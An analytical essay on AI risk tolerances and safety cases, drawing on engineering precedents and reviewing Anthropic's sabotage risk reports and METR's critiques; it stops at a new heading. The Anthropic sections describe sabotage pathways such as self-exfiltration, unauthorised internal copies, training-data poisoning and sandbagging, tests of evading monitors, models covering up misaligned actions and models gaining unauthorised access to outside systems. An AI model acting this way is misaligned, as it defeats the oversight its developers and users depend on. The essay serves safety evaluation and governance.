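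The difficulty is making the tests resemble real attacks. An attacker who fails once will usually try again. If each attacker makes ten independent tries, the safeguards must let through no more than about one try in 10,000, and the company needs 30,000 tests with no failures. But real tries aren't independent. If one published jailbreak defeats the safeguards every time, all 100 attempts that year may get through, however many older jailbreaks the company tested.

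The starting figures are just as uncertain. If the chance of catastrophe per attempt is really 0.01%, a tenfold reduction is enough. If that chance is as assumed but there are 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the safeguards have to reduce the risk 10,000-fold. The company can measure how often its filter fails, but it has to rely on expert judgement to estimate how many people want to build a weapon and how many of them could finish one.

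A risk tolerance must also specify whether it covers each company separately or all of them together. If ten companies each accept a risk of one catastrophe in 1,000 years, the public faces a risk of one in 100 years. HSE's limit applies to a single site, where the people at risk live nearby, whereas someone anywhere in the world can use an AI model to harm people far away.

### Who should choose the number

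Khlaaf and Myers West want elected and public bodies to set the risk tolerance for AI. They build on Starr, who thought a society starts to look autocratic when the experts who estimate a risk also decide how much of it is acceptable.

Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One counts the total, so a year's disability for one person weighs the same as a day's disability for 365 people. The other treats the single person's year as worse, because each further day harms that person more than the last. According to Starr, autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the total, while democracies combine the two methods. HSE's limits also combine them, with one set protecting each individual and the other restricting accidents that kill many people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers who invoke an arms race with China expect the public to accept individual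 harm for a supposed collective gain, without consulting it.

They also reject average human performance as the standard for AI in defence, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This concern is fair for a model that picks military targets, but less convincing for robotaxis, where a comparison with human drivers shows how many people get hurt, whatever the cause of each crash.

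Khlaaf and Myers West propose bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to agree on tolerable levels of harm, including numbers of deaths. They concede that this could take years or decades.

Their claim that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation fits the history less well than they suggest. Starr's two numbers, which they cite as an example, were one engineer's proposal, and he had founded the electricity industry's research institute. Most of the proposals that Solomon and Nelson collected also came from experts and industry groups. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from engineers and regulators working with accident statistics.

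In the nuclear case, a public body then chose among the proposals, and for Canvey Island, ministers answered to Parliament for the decision. By this standard, it is acceptable for AI companies to propose a tolerance, but no public authority accepts, changes or rejects it. California and the EU require companies to write down their thresholds, which gives such an authority something to review, but neither has set a tolerance.

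### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit risk, which is what people care about. For example, a risk threshold might cap how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. But nobody can estimate such chances reliably yet, whereas a company can test what its model can do. They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

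Speed limits work similarly. The police can't measure the chance that a particular driver will kill someone, but they can measure the car's speed. The limit makes sense only because the council considered the risk of deaths when setting it. OpenAI's published frameworks set capability thresholds without stating a tolerable level of harm, so an outsider can't judge whether the thresholds are too high.

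Koessler and colleagues, like Khlaaf and Myers West, think regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. The two groups differ mainly over what companies should do until regulators act.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues try to combine the two kinds of threshold in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A company first states its risk tolerance. It then chooses a *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a biology test, and a *key control indicator*, such as the share of jailbreaks its safeguards stop. For each level of the risk indicator, it works out the level of the control indicator that would keep the risk within the tolerance. In the example above, a test score that implies a 1% chance of catastrophe per attempt would require safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts.

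The advantage is that safeguards get stricter as the model gets more capable, and an outsider can check whether the safeguards match the capability. The weak point is the step from the test score to the 1%. The company has to model how an attack would unfold and assign a probability to each stage, and a mistake in either makes the required level of protection wrong too.

Leveson's warning about probability estimates that leave out design errors and bad management also applies to such a model. The early record of nuclear power supports the warning. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor each year. At that rate, there was only a 2% chance of a core melt in the roughly 440 years of operation that American reactors had accumulated by the end of 1979. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in March of that year. By 1982, according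 to Solomon and Nelson, estimates had risen to between 4 and 8 in 10,000, roughly ten times the original figure.

A tenfold revision suggests that the first estimate was poor, although one accident alone could have been bad luck. The estimate was still usable in a scheme like Starr's, because a tenfold error in a 10,000-fold margin leaves a 1,000-fold margin. Estimates of AI misuse could easily be wrong by more than tenfold, since they depend on what attackers choose to do and on abilities that change with every new model.

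When uncertainty is large, HSE gives more weight to how bad the consequences could be and less to how likely they are, and it demands stricter controls as the uncertainty grows. The AI companies' emphasis on severity therefore has a better engineering precedent than their critics allow. But HSE would also expect a company to adopt every further safeguard unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no comparable test for when it may stop adding safeguards.

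## Safety cases: the frontier AI version and the assurance engineers' critique

An AI company that has settled on a tolerable level of risk still has to show that a particular model stays within it. Companies in several British industries do this for their own systems with a safety case. A UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) standard, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". In that paper, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York support using safety cases for frontier AI, but they think the version AI researchers have developed leaves out much of what makes a safety case useful.

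### From British reactors to oil platforms

Britain's nuclear industry adopted the first formal safety cases in 1965. In other industries, regulators mostly checked whether a plant followed detailed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question this approach, because the rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole plant.

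One of those accidents destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases, and regulations in 1992 made them compulsory offshore. The regulator assumes that an installation is unsafe until the operator makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Cullen's later warning that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

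### A safety case in four lines

For the family with a small child and a swimming pool, a minimal safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our two-year-old can't reach the water while no adult is watching |
| Context | This house and garden, until the child turns three |
| Argument | The only ways to the water are over the fence and through the gate. The child can't climb the fence, and the gate latches by itself |
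| Evidence | The fence is 1.5 metres high and has no footholds. The gate latched in all 200 tests |

The 200 successful tests look impressive on their own, but a neighbour who reads the argument can notice the word "only" and point out that the kitchen door also opens onto the pool. The parents can tell from the context when to review the case, since a three-year-old may well be able to climb the fence.

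A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The most common method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Timothy Kelly described in his 1999 doctoral thesis at York. GSN calls claims "goals", the reasoning that divides them "strategies", and items of evidence "solutions", and gives each its own shape. The pool diagram would have the main claim at the top, a strategy of considering every route to the water, and separate goals for the fence and the gate. If the latch broke, the parents could see at once which claims had lost their support. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

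Drawing a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound. A diagram can follow the notation correctly and still leave out something the argument needs to address.

### The frontier AI version

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed proposal for safety cases for frontier AI. Under this proposal, a developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe while a system is in use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four types and illustrates them with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

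| Type of argument | Why the diamond is safe | Claim about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | It might be able to, but the restrictions on it prevent this |
| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | It could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says so | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it safe |

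An inability argument starts with a *red team*, a group that looks for plans that people or the model itself could follow to cause a disaster. The red team then designs harmless tasks that anyone following those plans would need to be able to do, such as answering questions about how to develop a biological weapon. Because a model may hide what it can do, the developers train it on worked examples of the tasks before testing it. If it still fails, they conclude that it couldn't carry out the plans either.

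This conclusion depends on whether the red team thought of the right plans. Users may also build software around the released model that makes it more capable. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, meaning that the model should also fail at much easier versions of the tasks. They rate inability arguments as strong and practical now, but useless for very capable systems, which will succeed at the tasks. Developers would then have to use the arguments further down the table. They rated sixteen specific arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness with more powerful AI, and none got full marks on all three.

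Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, connect safety cases to the frontier safety frameworks. In a safety case, a company would have to explain why a model below its framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release, not just show that it had followed the framework. The published frameworks mostly leave out this explanation.

Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case sets a numerical target of less than a one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence consists of capability tests, expert consultation, a red team's report and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. They don't claim this evidence would be enough, and it clearly wouldn't be, because no capability test can distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in 100,000.

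The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since helped write several templates. Each gives the structure of an argument, and a company fills in its own results. One template is for arguing that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks, and another is for arguing that control measures would contain a model its developers don't trust. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

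### The York critique

Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins et al. reply that this record offers little support if the AI version drops the methods behind it. That is a good point, but the record itself is also weaker than one might expect. Buhl et al. concede, citing Habli's own work among others, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

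Feakins and colleagues at York mainly criticize AI developers for starting the safety case too late. Under MOD guidance, engineers start it at the concept stage so that it can influence the design, but AI developers mostly propose to finish a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because the engines passed their tests. An AI company that followed the engineers' practice would decide before training whether to remove texts about weapons from the training data, and would record its reasons.

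This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues, who "specifically focus on deployment decisions", better than it fits Buhl and colleagues. Buhl's group wants developers to sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards such as data filtering, and revise it after release if someone finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief. In earlier work, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismissed some criticism of safety cases for falsely assuming that engineers write them only at the end of development. Habli now thinks that assumption is largely true for frontier AI.

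Feakins and colleagues also find claims with no argument connecting them to their evidence. In their example, the cyberattack template, the top claim is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and one of the two claims beneath it is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". The template lists evidence for this lower claim but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient, as if the parents had presented their 200 gate tests as proof that the pool was safe. The York group's own diagram also attaches evidence directly to its lowest claims, which GSN allows. But those claims are narrow, such as that training reduced a certain kind of output, whereas a claim of "no risk" from attacks nobody has invented yet needs a great deal of explanation.

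Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the company's safety case. The term comes from Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). This inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) considered and rejected this idea, and that AI researchers have turned a replacement into a supplement. But they don't say why the MOD rejected it. Adding a second document by different people is also a different proposal from rewriting or renaming the first.

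They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn parts of safety cases into fixed rules, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. But Clymer and colleagues want such rules only "where appropriate", and aviation already combines fixed requirements with broader judgements about safety.

The remaining criticism concerns hazard identification. AI researchers usually start with catastrophes, and Clymer and colleagues give thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as examples. Feakins and colleagues point out that one flaw can cause harms of very different sizes. A model with a badly specified goal might flatter a vulnerable user into a bad decision or, in another setting, contribute to a disaster. They ask whether the flaw becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. A system safety engineer would record it as a hazard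 in both settings and rate the severity of the harm in each.

### The York authors' own case

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative, written in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context, such as public access over the internet. The argument covers two hazardous events. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is output that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each event, the company must show that it has sufficient controls during development, at release and afterwards.

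The company controls CBRN output by filtering weapons-related material from the training data, training the model to withhold what it learned despite the filtering, checking the identity of certain users, and monitoring what the model produces. It addresses deceptive alignment with training methods meant to make the model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reaches its answers. It also examines the model's internals for signs that the model can detect when it is being tested, and after release it monitors for reasoning that doesn't match the model's behaviour.

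This improves on a case that rests only on tests before release, because a reader can ask what the company did at each stage. But the published version has "X%" wherever a result should go, so it shows only what such a case would look like. It also doesn't say how the company should find its hazards. It lists the two events, both familiar from earlier AI safety writing, followed by "etc" and a note that someone should establish confidence that the list is complete. A systematic method such as STPA could help the company identify hazards.

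Each goal in the diagram requires "sufficient" controls, but the diagram gives no figure for what is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that reduced scheming, or covert pursuit of the wrong aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the model could do when it schemes, and on a target set outside the safety case.

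### Meeting a target and setting one

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies have confused setting a safety target with showing that a system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework referred to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". Engineers set the target first, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it. A company that derives the target from its own safety case is in effect accepting whatever failure rate it measures.

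Khlaaf and Myers West also object that DeepMind lists safety cases among its mitigations, or measures that reduce risk. Writing a safety case doesn't make a model safer unless someone changes the model or its safeguards as a result. They add that Anthropic, in its framework, promised arguments that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe" but didn't specify how large or how probable a catastrophe it meant.

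They are right about the logic, but engineering practice is less uniform than they suggest. UL 4600, for example, lets the company that writes the safety case define "safe". Buhl and colleagues accept that developers may choose their own objectives when no regulator has set them, as long as reviewers examine the choice as well as the argument. That is probably the best arrangement available until a public authority sets a target.

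### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Poor design and modifications since the 1960s had created a risk that leaking fuel would touch pipes at 400 degrees (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up with the defence firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

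The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Engineers disagree about whether to blame safety cases or the people who prepare them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident (the passage is reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

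Leveson's main objection would apply even to a carefully written case. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which is known as confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the case may adopt the same thinking instead of challenging it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins count confirmation bias among the credible objections to safety cases.

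In a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List (*NYTimes*, 2014), Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University questioned how serious the bias is, asking why it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the American regulator. Many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. His question was reasonable in 2014, but after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised the regulator for leaving too much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff.

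A more practical reply is to address doubts within the safety case. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to safety cases, has authors record *defeaters*, or reasons a claim or argument might be wrong. Authors must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or acknowledge any remaining doubt. The kitchen door is a defeater for the pool's safety case, and the parents could deal with it by fitting a lock that the child can't reach.

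Khlaaf and Myers West write that defeaters have "long" since addressed the criticism of confirmation bias. This seems too optimistic, because someone still has to think of the defeaters, and a team convinced that its aircraft is "safe anyway" won't look hard for them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the case. This proposal is close to the risk case that the York authors dismiss.

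### How sure can anyone be?

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyberattack template to find out how much confidence a decision-maker could place in its conclusion. They use a weather forecast to explain how this confidence differs from the risk itself. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have been right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is. Similarly, if the conclusion of a safety case is that the risk is acceptable, readers still have to judge how likely that conclusion is to be right.

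The researchers took a small fragment of the case with seven components, all of which have to be sound for the conclusion to follow. If the components are independent and the reader has the same confidence c in each, then 95% confidence in the conclusion requires

c⁷ = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

To be 95% sure of a conclusion that depends on seven components, a reader would have to be about 99.3% sure of each one. Adding up the doubts gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%. A reader who was 95% sure of each component could be only about 70% sure of the conclusion. A case with 70 components would need more than 99.9% confidence in each, which is hard to imagine for a judgement such as how much better hackers will get at using a model over the next year.

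The arithmetic improves if several arguments support the same claim. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. Barrett and colleagues note that using several arguments might help, but leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

Even 95% confidence would not be enough for a target like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the yearly risk is below one in ten million, and the risk is one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The 5% doubt alone contributes a yearly risk of one in 20,000, which is 500 times the target. When the claimed risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the safety case adds far more to the overall risk than the figure in its top claim.

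The individual confidence figures are uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts who make estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. This makes the process easier to repeat, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway wrote in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that they knew of little evidence that such techniques give trustworthy results, even in conventional engineering. Barrett and colleagues found the exercise worthwhile mainly because looking for doubts improves the safety case.

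### Will companies write good ones?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce rigorous safety cases when they matter most. If a company builds AI within four years that outperforms the best human experts, Greenblatt puts the chance that it could then make a "high-assurance" case at less than 20%. Such a case might have to show that the company's total contribution to existential risk is below 0.25%.

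One obstacle to a good safety case is security, because the company would have to protect the model's weights against the most capable state hackers. Another is scheming, because even if the evidence were unusually good and reduced the chance of scheming to 3%, the company would need a further twelvefold reduction to reach 0.25%. Greenblatt also expects companies to carry on without a good case, since making one could take years and competitors would overtake them. These are one researcher's estimates, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on the exact figures.

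In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases would also harm researchers' thinking by pushing them to look for reasons a model is safe. This pressure would be worse at a company that planned to release the model anyway and wanted to look good. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence for and against danger and needn't reach a conclusion. Anthropic has since published risk reports, and OpenAI has introduced safety cases.

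Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old worry about "paper safety", which applies to the AI version of the safety case but not to the engineers' version. They say that building a proper safety case means collecting evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants. The Nimrod example partly supports them, because its safety case was written decades after the aircraft entered service. But the MOD had standards, experienced contractors and an independent adviser, and the safety case was still worthless. Starting earlier also doesn't help if the company will go ahead whatever the safety case shows.

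The best argument for safety cases is that they require developers to show that their models are safe, so a lack of evidence counts against release. In a risk report, the same lack of evidence can look reassuring, and developers partly control what evidence exists. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would alarm anyone enough to stop them. Greenblatt suggests, as a compromise, that developers include a safety case in the risk report, where outside reviewers can criticise it.

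## Anthropic's misalignment risk reports and their outside review

Anthropic's risk reports come close to the compromise Greenblatt suggested. In each, the company argues that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has published reviews of several of these arguments. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Anthropic's Samuel Bowman called the first report the only document from a frontier company so far that could reasonably count as a safety case against loss of control.

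### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. *Sabotage* here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic excluded deliberate misuse by people and milder faults such as flattering users. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Anthropic wrote the report for practice, because Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which the company expected to need this kind of risk assessment.

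Anthropic based its conclusion on three claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It can't reliably hide what it is doing on such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The evidence came from capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour, monitoring inside the company, and experience with similar earlier models. Three tests dealt with sabotage directly. In SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing, but Opus 4 couldn't stop mentioning the side task when it reasoned in writing first. In the second test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and either its sabotage was obvious often enough to catch or its work was still good enough to use. The third test required sabotage rare enough to escape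 spot checks but frequent enough to succeed, and Opus 4 did very poorly under the most realistic conditions. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have brought out more ability.

The company then described nine pathways to harm and rated how much reassurance it got from each kind of evidence.

| Pathway | Harmful actions needed | Reassurance from the model's goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
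|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
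| Copying itself out of the company and running independently | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |

Anthropic chose these as intermediate events that nearly all of the risk would have to pass through. They are not catastrophes in themselves, so they are closer to hazards in Leveson's sense than to losses.

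In the first pathway, for example, a model could slow down safety research by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act would be simple, but the model would have to do this very often without looking much worse than people expected. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Opus 4 showed no sign of the persistent goals this would require. People also took part in all critical research, so the company thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. Monitoring added little reassurance, because a model can do poor work on purpose without first writing down that it intends to.

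Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, since a single simple action might cause one, but it also considered them the furthest from a catastrophe.

METR and a separate team at Anthropic both checked the argument in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. METR worked from unredacted drafts and other internal material for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion. METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and it acknowledged that a developer could game this kind of review.

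### Why three simple arguments were not enough

Bowman and colleagues had expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't attempt it, and that the company would stop it if it did. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models can "do a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that an unusual context would occasionally make a model act out of character. No frontier company had all the monitoring needed to show that it would stop a sabotage attempt.

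The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each pathway. This is more honest, but it lacks the protection of three independent arguments, where the conclusion would survive a mistake in one of them. Anthropic wrote that weakening any one of the combined argument's supports could increase the risk substantially.

The work took about six months, most of it spent gathering information from hundreds of people. The team asked who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. An analyst using STPA asks much the same questions about feedback. The team discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although the argument for two or three pathways depended on those permissions. This is good evidence that the exercise could improve the company's safety as well as describe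 it.

Bowman preferred the term "risk report" because in other fields "safety case" often implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics. That seems a little too modest, since the Ministry of Defence's definition requires a structured argument and a body of evidence for a particular use, and the pilot had both.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic followed the pilot with a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and a *Risk Report* (2026) that also covered other dangers. METR (2026) reviewed the first version it received of the Opus 4.6 report, then Anthropic's revision. In May, METR judged that the *Risk Report*'s section on AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version.

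Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* covered Claude Mythos Preview, which only certain customers could use. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had covered up what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

The next full report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". By then, the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system it called Model 2.

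Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August replaced the pilot's three claims with eight. Most of them concern three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most contexts | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

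The remaining claims are that the list of pathways is sufficient, that nobody is likely to have deliberately made a model misaligned, and that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities a model would need to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Much of the argument depends on this last claim, because Anthropic treats the lack of signs of hidden misalignment as evidence that there is none. That inference is reasonable only if a misaligned model couldn't hide the signs.

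METR gave its verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

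### How an argument from inability weakens

An argument from inability weakens most obviously when models gain the missing ability. In 2025, Opus 4's trouble with tasks longer than tens of minutes was an obstacle to sabotage, but newer models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

The other evidence can also become weaker, even if every test result stays the same. Suppose Anthropic initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous hidden goals. Suppose also that its checks never flag a model without such goals. If the checks would catch a dangerous model 99% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If a more capable model could hide its goals half the time, finding nothing lowers it only to about 5%, which is nearly 50 times as high.

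Testers therefore need to know whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the pilot, Anthropic found clear signs that Opus 4 recognised it was being tested in about 5% of automated audit conversations, and saw little change in its behaviour. Anthropic saw warning signs in the next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and did not extend the pilot's conclusion to them. In August 2026, it listed as limitations that models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believed.

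Capability tests can also become too easy. The security commentary on the August report points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached their ceiling. When models get nearly everything right, the score no longer shows how much more they can do.

Developers can build up other arguments before the argument from inability fails. Clymer and colleagues suggested moving to arguments from control and then from trustworthiness. METR's October verdict implies that Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training were not yet good enough to replace the argument from inability. In the pilot, the company had predicted that it would soon need much stronger safeguards and alignment assessments.

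### The reports by engineering standards

Anthropic does best at recording counter-arguments. In the pilot, it followed each main claim with a discussion of whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. The August report has a section on limitations and includes a review by Claude. These passages are similar to the defeaters in Assurance 2.0. But authors who record a doubt still have to resolve it or count it against the conclusion. A rating of "low" doesn't show how much the doubts affected the rating.

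The list of pathways has less support. Bowman's team refined it through argument until they were reasonably confident that ruling out its nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly. The August list has eight pathways and no longer includes leaks. Anthropic gives about two pages to the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Readers can check the reasoning about each pathway but have no systematic way to look for a missing one. Anthropic has already traced who would notice and respond to strange behaviour, so it could turn that work into a control structure and examine each command in it.

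Neither report sets a numerical risk target. In the pilot report, Anthropic said its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is understandable, but without a number, outside readers can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" was a small increase or a hundredfold one. A British regulator would at least ask what level of risk the company considers intolerable and why it couldn't reduce the risk further.

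Anthropic has updated its argument far more often than the Nimrod's managers updated theirs. But its first report came out about five months after Opus 4, when newer models were already in use. The report also left out most evidence from after the model's release so that the argument could apply to similar models later. Safety engineers would usually look instead for evidence from use that contradicts their case.

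A discovery in 2026 shows why this matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The lapse concerned a different part of the risk report, but it made Anthropic's earlier rating too optimistic because a safeguard wasn't running everywhere the company thought it was. Tracking a simple indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires, such as the share of conversations passing through the filters, would probably have revealed the gap.

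The other discovery concerned cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only after assembling transcripts for METR in August, which turned up a set that the search had missed. That case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, so Anthropic had written its February reports without knowing about it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing similar or worse.

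### Independent assessment on Europe's railways

The European Union's railway rules are an established example of outside assessment. Under Regulation 402/2013, a company planning a significant change, such as new signalling, must identify the hazards, record them and show how it will control each one. It can do this by following accepted codes of practice, comparing the change with a similar system that has proved safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. For a technical failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the benchmark is about one failure per billion operating hours.

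An assessment body then checks the company's method and results. This body must be accredited or officially recognized, and it must not help design, build or operate the system it assesses. The company remains responsible for the final decision, but it must document its reasons wherever it disagrees with the assessor. It must also declare in writing that it controls every identified hazard to an acceptable level. A public authority must authorize a new type of train before it enters service.

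The railway system doesn't rely on financial independence, since the railway company normally chooses and pays its assessor. METR was more independent financially, since Bowman described it as having no financial relationship with Anthropic. The railway assessor's advantages over METR are a common method, a recognised qualification and an authority that can refuse permission.

### METR inside Anthropic

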